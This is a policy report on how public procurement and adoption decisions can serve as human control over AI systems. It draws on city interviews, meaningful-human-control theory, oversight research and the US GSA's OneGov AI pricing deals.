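# Procurement and adoption decisions as human control over AI systems

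## Buying an AI system: who decides, and at what stages

Public procurement is the formal process a government body uses to buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Officials follow much the same rules for artificial intelligence as for school buses. Most public bodies that use AI buy it. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) cite a US senator's statement that federal agencies bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Scholars put the share even higher in states and cities. The paper draws on interviews with employees of seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

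An organisation that buys an AI system chooses whether to have one at all, which one, on what terms and for what job, but it does not write the code or pick the training data. An adoption decision is an organisation's choice to put an AI system to a particular use. It can happen without a formal purchase, for instance when staff sign up for a free tool. The full formal purchase is still the best place to start, because each choice in it happens at a set stage and a named person is responsible for it.

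### From stated need to renewal

In a hypothetical case, an American city pays benefits to 40,000 households. Its benefits office has six investigators, who can look into about 2,000 claims a year. The office's manager wants software that ranks claims by risk of fraud so that the investigators can start with the riskiest. The ranking would largely determine who gets investigated, though the software would not stop anyone's payment.

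The manager and the programme staff begin by writing down the need. At this stage the city could still hire two more investigators, check claims at random, or redesign a confusing form that produces honest mistakes. If the staff write "obtain an AI fraud-scoring tool" instead of "find overpayments sooner", they rule out these options before anyone outside the office has seen the request.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a White House memo that binds federal agencies but not cities, requires an agency to convene a wider team at this stage. The team is likely to include people from purchasing, IT, privacy, civil rights and law, and it lists the likely risks. The agency also makes an initial estimate of whether the system will count as high-impact AI, meaning roughly that its output will be a principal basis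 for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services.

The manager and a procurement officer, the official who runs purchases, then do market research by talking to suppliers and watching demonstrations. The requirement can still change at this stage, and it tends to shift towards what suppliers sell. Johnson and colleagues found that demos resembling sales pitches gave sales representatives considerable influence over how city staff understood AI's benefits and harms. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to ask for demonstrations in conditions close to actual use, including on the agencies' own networks.

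The city then publishes a request for proposals, which sets out what it needs and invites suppliers to bid. Programme staff describe the task, IT staff add technical requirements, a lawyer attaches the city's standard contract, and the procurement officer controls the timetable. Any of them can add a question before the request is published, but afterwards the city mostly has to judge the bids on the questions it asked. If nobody asked how often the tool wrongly flags honest claimants, suppliers may well leave it out, since those in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often omitted basic information unless staff requested it.

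Scoring can be quite mechanical. A procurement specialist in one of those cities showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten employees scored every supplier from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the project team's qualifications. They then met to compare scores and picked three suppliers for live demonstrations. Evaluators in the invented city can choose any bidder or none, but they choose by the criteria on the scorecard. Ordinary software criteria (security, ease of use, fit with existing systems) do not measure whether a ranking of claims has anything to do with fraud. Reviewers of conventional software usually assume that it does what its makers programmed it to do.

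Once the city has a preferred supplier, the lawyer and the procurement officer negotiate the price, ownership of the claims data, the amount of technical support, and who pays if a claimant sues over bias. Both sides usually start from templates that their own lawyers wrote. One city in the study had trouble reaching its supplier and then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Several employees came to regret the terms they had agreed to, but only after a system had caused harm, and cities often did not renegotiate.

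Cities differ in who awards the contract. Some require staff to bring every contract before the elected council, while others require no council vote. A council that does vote can refuse the contract or send it back, but it is poorly placed to reconsider whether the city should rank claimants by computer, because by then the city has a chosen supplier, a price and a department waiting for the system.

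Testing should come before all this, and in federal agencies it partly does. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test the systems on offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign a contract before they could access systems behind a supplier's paywall. So the invented city runs its acceptance tests after the award. These are the tests a buyer runs on its own cases before it accepts or deploys a system. The city feeds in last year's 2,000 investigated claims, whose outcomes it knows, and checks where the tool ranks the real frauds. The sample is flawed because investigators had picked those claims when something looked odd. By this stage the city has started paying, but it can still adjust the settings, demand fixes if the contract allows it, or decline to go live.

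The next stage is putting the tool into use. In a federal agency, an official must first sign an authorization to operate, but that requirement comes from information-security law, and a secure system can still rank the wrong people. In a city, the head of the benefits office may decide alone. Some of the cities in the study required an IT review, while others treated it as optional advice. In one city, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting IT. Privacy staff had a say mainly where a city already had a privacy programme. Several choices made at this stage cost almost nothing but matter a great deal to claimants: how far down the list investigators go, whether they see the score before they open the file, and whether some checks stay random.

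After the launch, the city has to check whether the tool keeps working, and it may have to do so without the supplier's help. One department in the study wanted to monitor a gunshot-detection system, but the supplier gave it no performance figures or advice, so it had to create its own measures.

Renewal reopens most of the earlier choices, at least formally. The manager and the procurement officer can let the contract lapse, renegotiate its terms or seek new offers. Federal agencies should, where practicable, set "sunset criteria", the conditions under which they would retire a system, and the memo's requirements apply to both new contracts and renewals of older ones. Renewal may be years away, though, since some of the state AI contracts in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) run for a decade or more.

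### Three decisions that look like one

Three decisions brought the fraud tool into use in the invented city: to use AI for ranking claims at all, to choose this system over the others, and to switch it on for this use. People there will talk about them as a single "decision to buy the fraud tool".

These decisions need different evidence, which is the main reason to keep them separate. Whether to rank claims by computer depends on how much fraud there is, what an investigation does to an innocent family, and how well random checks or a better form would work. Choosing a system means comparing bids. Whether to switch it on should depend on how it performs on this city's claims when these six investigators use it. A city can be right to pick the best of four products and also right not to use it. Approval for one use doesn't extend to another, so if the child-welfare department asks to borrow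 the fraud tool, someone has to decide again.

In practice the three overlap. A request for proposals for an AI fraud tool presupposes an answer to the first question, often one chosen by whoever drafted the request. If the city must sign a contract before it can try the software, it commits the money before it has evidence about performance, and deciding later not to go live looks like waste.

The timing of a risk assessment affects which decisions it can inform. In some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, staff could complete an assessment from a statement of purpose, before anyone had chosen a supplier. Other cities' forms required facts about a particular system, such as its performance, so staff could complete them only once they had a candidate. An assessment of the purpose can inform the decision whether to use AI at all. An assessment of a specific product comes too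 late for that, but is better suited to deciding whether to switch the system on. In many cities the assessment had no immediate consequence either way.

### The chain of supply

Supplying an AI system usually involves more than the single company described so far. Suppose the fraud tool also writes a short explanation of why each claim scored high. The company that sells the tool probably rents access to the language model behind those explanations from a model developer, the firm that trained the model. The city may also buy the tool from a reseller, a firm that holds a government contract and sells other companies' products through it. That makes four parties: the model developer, the product company, the reseller and the buyer.

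In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The result looks more like a web than a chain, since one firm may supply cloud computing, models and finished applications at once. The map leaves out undisclosed deals.

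Vendors have long sold AI products built on other companies' services. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, cite exam-monitoring software sold to universities that ran on Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. If the underlying service is biased, every product built on it inherits the bias, and a customer who notices a problem may struggle to work out where in the supply chain it began. Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along the chain any one participant can see, which is sometimes only a step or two.

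A public agency often has no contract with the model's developer because each sale in the chain is a separate agreement between two parties. The developer has terms with the product company, the product company with the reseller, and the reseller with the agency. Buying through a reseller is also convenient because the agency can add a product to the reseller's existing contract by amendment.

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for the US government, announced an "agreement with Anthropic" to supply its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contract awards, sets out how GSA did this through an existing contract with Carahsoft, a reseller that offers products from more than 300 other companies on that contract.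 GSA had added Claude to the contract in July and then changed the price list. Ask Sage, an AI company that also sells through Carahsoft, objected to the $1 price. GAO dismissed the complaint because it does not review changes to a contract already in force, and it added that Ask Sage, as only a supplier to Carahsoft, had no standing to argue that the change went beyond the contract's scope. GAO also dismissed Ask Sage's parallel complaint over OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, which GSA had added to the same contract.

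GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* defines a "Service Provider" as a firm that supplies, runs or licenses the AI, directly or through others, but has not signed the government's contract. A revised draft in June 2026 distinguished four roles, including the model's developer and the firm that integrates it into a product. The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* that some of these providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

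### Meaningful human control

Whether buying gives people control over AI depends on what counts as control. The most developed account comes from the debate in the 2010s among diplomats, campaigners and scholars about weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", which means that people, not computers, should ultimately control decisions to use lethal force and answer for them. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where a person takes part in an attack without controlling it, such as by pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a related point about speed and scale, that a person cannot effectively supervise a system that acts far faster than people can.

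The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use before anyone had said exactly what it required, and lawyers still disagree about it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents a philosophical theory of such control, with two conditions, that is intended to apply beyond weapons.

They call one condition tracking. A system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that if the reasons or the facts were different, the behaviour would be different too. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its answers depended on the snow rather than on the animal, which was what its users cared about.

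The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. The condition is not met if an engineer knows the system's limits but feels no responsibility, while a user feels responsible but overestimates the system. The name comes from the way philosophers trace responsibility back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to drive well at the moment of the crash, but we still hold the driver responsible because of the earlier choice to drink before driving.

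Philosophers still use these two conditions, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies them to AI agents. Meeting both does not guarantee a good outcome, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also left open whose reasons a system has to track. The reasons might be those of the operator, a designer or a legislator, and people can disagree about which ones count. In the invented city, the manager wants to recover overpayments, while the council may care more that no family loses its rent money over a false alarm.

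## Why the decision to adopt can count as human control

The council in the invented city will never see a claimant's fraud score. If controlling the tool means intervening in individual cases, the investigators have some control but the council has none. The adoption decision counts as control only if people can also control a system by deciding in advance whether it runs, on which cases and under what conditions.

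### Control from a distance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the person in control need not be close to the outcome in space or time. A system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always respond to its operator's reasons, as long as it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of someone else along the chain. Their examples include designers, policy-makers and legislators. Buyers are not among them, but a council that votes on a fraud tool is doing something close to what a legislator does. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats this responsiveness as a matter of degree and contrasts it with classic control theory in engineering, which looks at the causal link between an operator and a machine.

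People who study weapons had already disagreed about this question. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy it, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others held that a human has to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that a deployment decision can be control, but they doubted that existing procedures are enough, because ordering a general to consider the relevant factors does not ensure that the general can assess them. The general would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off immediately.

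The tracking condition requires the system's behavior in use to respond to the buyer's reasons. The city wants to find overpayments without accusing honest families, so a claim that looks odd for an innocent reason should not rank near the top of the list. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want this responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, so the city needs test results, not just the supplier's word. The buyer usually can't retrain the model, but it can change the conditions in which the model is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may still be under control if road planners give it a separate lane. Similarly, the city could avoid using the tool on the kinds of claim it ranks badly.

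The tracing condition requires a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, so the pilot's real chance to exercise judgement comes before the flight, when the pilot has a duty to check, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow the right action. If the pilot skips this check and the system then prevents the right action, the pilot is responsible for having skipped it. If the pilot did check but an engineer had designed the system badly, the engineer is responsible. Designers also have a duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. By analogy, the benefits manager should examine the fraud tool before it goes live, and the supplier should allow this.

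### Policy inside the product

The supplier's engineers know the product far better than any official does. But Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that many of these judgements are public policy, which officials should not leave to the engineers.

One of Mulligan and Bamberger's cases concerns fraud in food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. In 2002 the Department of Agriculture relied on an algorithm that flagged suspicious card transactions, and the department barred several grocery shops that served Muslim East African communities. The warning signs included large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollars. A reporter found ordinary explanations. Women in these communities often shopped in groups of two or three, many families lacked transport and bought in bulk, sometimes a whole goat, and customers ordered meat by the dollar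 rather than by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that whether to use one model for all shoppers or separate models for different groups was a policy decision.

They find policy at five points in a system: what it optimises, what it measures, what type of model it uses, what data it learns from, and how staff work with it. Tools that predict reoffending, for example, measure re-arrests because nobody can observe every crime that a released prisoner commits, so a neighbourhood with more police looks more criminal. How staff work with a system can depend on a default setting. Amazon's facial-recognition product Rekognition had a default confidence threshold of 80%. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union found that, at this threshold, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in an arrest database. Amazon's guide recommended 99% for many police uses. A police department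 that keeps the default is choosing to flag more innocent people in order to miss fewer suspects, whether or not anyone there notices the choice.

Wisconsin courts used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, in sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged this, and in 2017 the US government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about how the program should account for gender, and it had apparently left that choice to the vendor.

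Mulligan and Bamberger blame a "procurement mindset". The rules for public buying protect things like price and fair competition, and generally only losing bidders can challenge a decision. US federal law also exempts contracts from the public notice and comment it requires for many new regulations. An agency can buy a product with a built-in fraud criterion without inviting comments, even if it might have to invite them before writing the same criterion into a regulation. Mulligan and Bamberger want a "policymaking mindset" instead. Agencies would draw on shared teams of technical experts, give reasons good enough to comply with the legal ban on "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, and let the public see the political choices. They also want systems that show staff their built-in values and let people keep questioning and adjusting them. They do not ask for this in every technology purchase,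 as The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* points out.

How much control a buyer has over an AI system depends on the product. Open Contracting Partnership (2025), a non-profit that works on public purchasing, found that public bodies mostly buy off-the-shelf licences for lower-risk jobs, such as writing assistance and document management. Buyers of off-the-shelf products have little say over the training data or the model, but they can still refuse the product, limit it to certain jobs and change some settings.

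### Justification before adoption

Many governments have let agencies use an algorithm as long as a person checks its outputs. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents on such checks. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

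Most of the evidence that Green collected suggests that people oversee algorithms badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several US jurisdictions departed from their risk tools, they often did so to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make oversight worse by raising people's trust in wrong answers. It is also odd that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

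The evidence is mixed. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, and in some experiments people work better with an algorithm if they must first make a preliminary decision without seeing its suggestion. These studies are also at least five years old, and many concern risk scores and similar predictions. Green therefore concludes that an agency should assume human oversight will fail unless it can show otherwise.

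Green proposes that the agency justify the system in writing before it adopts it, in these steps:

1. The agency asks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that it would be wrong however accurate the system was. Green puts police facial recognition in this group.
2. It asks how much the decision depends on discretion in individual cases and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the task. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work. In mixed cases people decide alone by default, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.
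3. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency tests them together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It goes ahead only if decisions improve and people can do the overseeing that the plan assigns to them.
4. It plans how to monitor the arrangement after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
5. It publishes the report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has worked this way for surveillance technology since 2018: departments must report on a proposed technology, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval.

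In the invented city, the testing step would mean giving the six investigators old claims, some with scores and some without, and seeing whether the scores helped them. An experiment with six people is very small, so most cities would probably need to pool their tests or use results from elsewhere.

Councillors who approve an AI system can be as credulous as the police officers who oversee it, but they can look at many cases at once. An investigator who sees a single wrong score has little to show that it is wrong, while councillors can compare 2,000 scores with known outcomes and calculate an error rate. They also have weeks to decide, at least in principle.

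### Four questions

These arguments give reasons to treat adoption as a point of control, but many adoption decisions provide no control. Four questions help identify the decisions that do provide it. The questions draw on the sources above, but their selection and order are this report's own.

1. Could the answer have been no?
2. Did the people deciding know enough?
3. Do their requirements bind the supplier?
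4. Can they reverse the decision?

The tracking condition requires a decision to respond to reasons, so refusal must be possible. If the city would have bought the fraud tool whatever the tests showed, its decision did not meet this condition, and the review beforehand was only for show. A record without refusals proves little by itself, because staff may drop weak proposals before anyone votes. Evidence that reviews have changed at least some plans is more informative.

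For adoption to count as human control, the people deciding need to know roughly how often the system errs on cases like theirs, who suffers from the errors, and which default settings they are accepting. They don't need to be able to build it. Wisconsin did not know enough if nobody there knew how COMPAS used gender.

A requirement also has to reach someone who can carry it out. The city can resolve that the tool must not penalise people for moving house often, but the resolution has no effect if the contract omits this requirement and the supplier declines to check whether the tool meets it. The problem continues after the contract is signed because some systems keep learning in use and, as Mulligan and Bamberger note, those changes continue to set policy.

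The people who decide to adopt an AI system will get something wrong, so they need to be able to reverse the decision. A city that has dismissed its investigators and discarded its old procedures is stuck with the system, though it could have foreseen this.

A buyer's strength on one question can partly make up for weakness on another. Knowing little about a system at the start is less dangerous if the buyer can easily stop using it and someone watches the results. Knowledge helps a buyer much less if they were never free to refuse, which is why refusal comes first.

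### The "regulatory hallucination"

In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells disputes the idea that public buyers can regulate AI through contracts. The British government had left much of the oversight of public-sector AI to "regulation by contract", in which it announces broad principles and buyers turn them into contract terms. Sanchez-Graells calls this a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible, confident answer that is wrong.

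One difficulty is that the buyer has to police both the supplier and the public department that wants the system. Orla Lynskey, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains that a purchasing office normally acts for the department, so it is unrealistic to expect it to restrain that department, especially if both sit in the same organisation. The other difficulty is that principles like fairness have to be turned into technical requirements. Where official guidance is thin, the supplier bases these requirements on industry standards or its own preferences, and may then assess its own compliance. Sanchez-Graells calls this drift of decisions towards the supplier "regulatory tunnelling".

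Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* (2024) similarly argues that public buyers lack technical skill and a regulator's institutional position, and are open to capture by the industry. Schools aren't expected to test the paint on the toys they buy, because standards bodies and laboratories do that. AI is harder to certify than paint because its dangers depend on what the buyer uses it for.

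Much of this is right. In the cities described earlier, suppliers left out basic facts unless staff asked for them, which gives little reason for confidence in buyers' skill. The law also doesn't necessarily require anyone to ask whether to adopt at all. When the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, Sanchez-Graells noted in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* that EU law put no specific constraint on public buyers' primary decision to adopt digital technologies.

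But Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority to certify systems and authorise their deployment. This authority would still decide before a system is used, and could refuse it, but it would have more expertise than the purchasing office and less interest in the purchase. So the argument counts against leaving the decision to the purchasing office, but hardly against requiring a decision before use. The comparison with paint also leaves a role for the buyer. If the danger depends on the use, the city must still decide whether it should be ranking its claimants, even when the system is certified.

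Felix-Anselm van Lier, a researcher at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, is more hopeful about procurement itself. According to the school's summary, van Lier's article *Beyond the Transaction* (2026) argues that strategic procurement can strengthen AI governance across sectors and help keep deployment in line with public values and democratic accountability. In an earlier essay in *Government AI adoption*, van Lier suggested that procurement could link the rules that apply before deployment to the monitoring that should follow it, but conceded that current procurement does not do this. The two scholars therefore disagree less about how buyers perform now than about whether better procurement could fix the problems.

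### One choice and thousands of outputs

Asaro's worry about weapons also applies to tools that rank benefits claims. The council votes once to adopt the tool, which then ranks thousands of claims that no councillor imagined. It seems an exaggeration to say that the vote controlled what happened to any particular family.

Some important things, though, can only be controlled by a general decision, not case by case. Whoever sets the tool's threshold can see and change the rate of false alarms and how it differs between neighbourhoods, which an investigator reviewing a single file cannot do. The city can also decide at the outset to collect evidence on whether the tool's ranking works. For example, it can select 200 of its 2,000 yearly investigations at random and compare them with the ones the tool picked. If fraud turns up about as often in both groups, the ranking is useless.

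The objection is much stronger against open-ended products, because a general approval controls access to the product but little else. A council that approves a writing assistant for the benefits office has approved using it for emails and meeting notes and perhaps, without realising it, for drafting decisions on people's claims.

van Lier would respond by making the decision less of a single event. Detailed contracts create an "illusion of accountability", the essay argues, because they try to fix in advance what nobody can yet know. Under a "formal-relational" contract, the parties agree on how they will make decisions, share information and revise the work as they learn. The essay admits that this would not remove the supplier's advantage in expertise or make fairness easy to specify and verify. It might even deepen the problem that Sanchez-Graells describes, since a close working relationship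 is also a good way for a supplier to shape what its customer wants, and an agreement to cooperate is harder to enforce than a number. A sensible compromise might be to fix a few hard terms, such as the right to test and the right to stop, and leave the rest open to revision.

### Blame without power

After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because the chief and the vendors chose to put such an error-prone system into use.

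Moving the decision up to the adoption stage could simply make whoever approves the system the new scapegoat. Under US federal policy, for instance, an official signs to accept the risk of a high-impact system, but that official may have had neither the time to read the tests nor the authority to refuse.

A signature of that sort would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Their tracing condition calls for people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame after an accident. They recall a well-known example in which a captain tells a visitor named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all the prisoners will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility goes back to the captain, who set up the choice. Similarly, if the mayor has already promised the fraud tool to the press and the benefits manager finds the approval form on her desk the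 next morning, most of the responsibility for what follows belongs to the mayor.

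## How AI systems enter an organisation, with and without a decision

A benefits manager who is asked to approve an AI system can refuse. But most AI in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied arrived without a request for proposals, and often nobody from purchasing or the legal department reviewed it. Sometimes a single employee had subscribed to a service. In other cases a supplier had added AI to software that staff already used, so nobody in the city had decided to adopt it.

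### Nineteen employees in seven cities

Johnson and colleagues call their work the first empirical study of how US cities' purchasing practices shape decisions about AI. They interviewed 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and ten came from cities with more than 500,000 residents. The researchers started with their own professional contacts and asked them for introductions. Seven of the eight cities they invited agreed. Recruiting this way biases the sample, but it helped persuade people to take part. One participant's department was wary of studies led by researchers it didn't know.

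Each employee described their job, an example of an AI purchase, and what made such purchases difficult. The researchers defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so both licence-plate readers and chatbots counted. They sorted 23 hours of recordings into themes and checked what they heard against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates, where they could get them.

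Interviews like these can show how purchases happen, but they are a poor way to count them. The finding that most AI skips the formal process relies on staff reports, and staff did not always know what their city had bought. One employee believed that their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues said that it had. The study also leaves out suppliers and residents. Several cities were in their first year of reviewing AI, so some of those reviews have probably changed since. The underlying purchasing rules are decades old, and the researchers expect them to last.

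### Six routes around the formal purchase

Six other routes each skip some or all of the stages at which a city can object to a formal purchase.

Governments commonly let staff make small purchases without inviting bids. Olivia, a procurement director (all the names are pseudonyms), told Johnson and colleagues that spending thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. That makes sense for desks, where the main risk is wasting money, but much less for AI, since a $50 subscription can draft letters that refuse people's benefits. Below the threshold there is no request for proposals, so nobody asks the supplier the city's questions, and the city usually accepts the supplier's standard terms without negotiating. Adrian, an IT director, said his department struggled even to learn of such purchases before they were made.

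A purchasing card, a payment card that the government issues to its staff, can let an employee who wants an AI tool approve the purchase alone. In some of the cities, an employee could use one to buy a cheap AI service and start using it without notifying anyone.

Cities can also "piggyback", which means buying under a contract that another government has already negotiated with the supplier. This skips the solicitation and often any renegotiation. Piggybacking is safer than a card purchase in that another government has asked questions and bargained over terms, but that government did so for its own residents and its own purpose. If the invented city joined a neighbouring county's contract for a fraud tool, it would get the protections the county had negotiated, but no evidence about how the tool ranks the city's own claims.

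Free trials, pilots and gifts can escape procurement checks because payment triggers those checks. The best-known case is New Orleans, where the police used predictive software donated by the data company Palantir to decide where to send officers. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) explain in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that, as a gift, the software bypassed the usual checks, including debate and approval by the city council, and that council members did not know the partnership existed. The public found out in 2018. Pilots are usually more modest (one city ran a generative AI pilot for $5), and they can be the best way to learn whether a tool works. But when a pilot has no end date and staff come to rely on the tool, the later decision to adopt it only approves what they already do. US federal rules also exempt certain pilots from the safeguards for high-impact AI.

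When a supplier adds AI to software through an update, there may be no purchase to review. According to Johnson and colleagues, suppliers increasingly do this under existing contracts without notifying the public or city staff. Suppose the benefits office has used the same case-management program for years, and an update adds a button that summarises each claim. The original review of the program covered security and ease of use. Nobody has asked whether the summaries leave out facts that would clear a claimant, and investigators may be reading them the same day. One city stopped paying for Zoom, the video-calling service, because it objected to Zoom's AI notetaker. A city can refuse AI this way only if it can do without the software. Six of the 19 interviewees described struggling to disable AI features in software that their cities needed.

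The last route is an employee opening an AI tool in a browser without approval. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) cites a Thomson Reuters study from July 2026 in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. People may under-report unsanctioned use, so the true share could be higher. Adrian recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier, which might then have used the information to train its models. Unapproved use bypasses every check in the formal process. It also fails the tracing condition, because nobody with authority over the use knows about it.

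### What staff said about knowledge, leverage and upkeep

Even when a tool reached a reviewer, the reviewer was often in a weak position. Johnson and colleagues describe three kinds of difficulty, the first being that suppliers know far more than cities do. Staff in cities without AI standards often did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might make things up, and never discussed accuracy with the supplier.

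Better lists of questions for suppliers help only partly. Several cities had adopted questions from the FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, but struggled to interpret the answers. Jennifer, who manages a privacy programme, could ask a supplier for a model's R-squared value, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, but could not tell whether the value was good. Suppliers also tested their products on private datasets, so cities could not compare the products' scores. Many interviewees wanted someone else, such as an independent certifier, to vet the systems.

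The second difficulty was bargaining power. Some suppliers cooperated. One drone company was open about where its product performed badly, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those places. But the researchers heard many more stories of suppliers who would not cooperate. These suppliers refused to say whether they would train their models on city data, or to break down accuracy by demographic group, often citing intellectual property. Some would not let cities opt out of new AI features.

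How employees fared in these disputes depended partly on their authority within their own city government. Those who could block a purchase felt able to walk away from a bad offer. Others ran the AI review but could not influence the final decision, even when they had reasons to refuse, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards.

The third difficulty was deciding who should monitor and evaluate a system after launch. Four interviewees had evaluated systems themselves because suppliers gave them no results. Hugo, a chief information officer, liked doing so because it let the city choose what to measure and stopped the supplier from reporting only good news. Seven others thought monitoring and audits were the supplier's job. Johnson and colleagues mostly side with Hugo because they think city employees are better placed to represent residents. They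 are surely right that a supplier has little reason to publicise its own failures, though a small city may have nobody who can evaluate a system.

These interviews took place before nearly free AI tools were widely available in government. In a city, a low price lets a tool fall below the procurement threshold. Since 2025, the US federal government has set out to offer AI tools at low prices to its whole workforce.

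### OneGov and the one-dollar chatbot

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices for the whole federal government as if it were one buyer. The $1 offers for Claude and ChatGPT, which Ask Sage challenged, were among the programme's first AI deals. In September 2025 GSA (2025) announced access to xAI's Grok models for $0.42 per agency, GSA's lowest price at the time. Google charged $0.47 and the AI search company Perplexity $0.25. GSA's *OneGov IT* also listed Microsoft's Copilot assistant as free for the first year.

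The offers for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since switched to charging by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The following terms come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on 25 November 2026 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI).

| Product | Introductory price | Current terms |
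|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic Claude Enterprise | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 2027 |
| xAI Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |

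State and local governments can now use the OpenAI and Anthropic offers too, so the invented city could buy either product on terms GSA negotiated. Neither offer requires a minimum purchase.

GSA has a reasonable case for the programme. Agencies used to pay different prices for identical software, and a single buyer has more bargaining power. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said in GSA's (2026) announcement of the new OpenAI deal that agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". The same announcement credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. That figure is hard to interpret, because an agency saves money only on a tool it would otherwise have bought at the higher price.

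GSA's own buying advice is to start with a small group of users and measure the results, but OneGov was very large for a trial. FedScoop quoted a GSA official as saying that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people.

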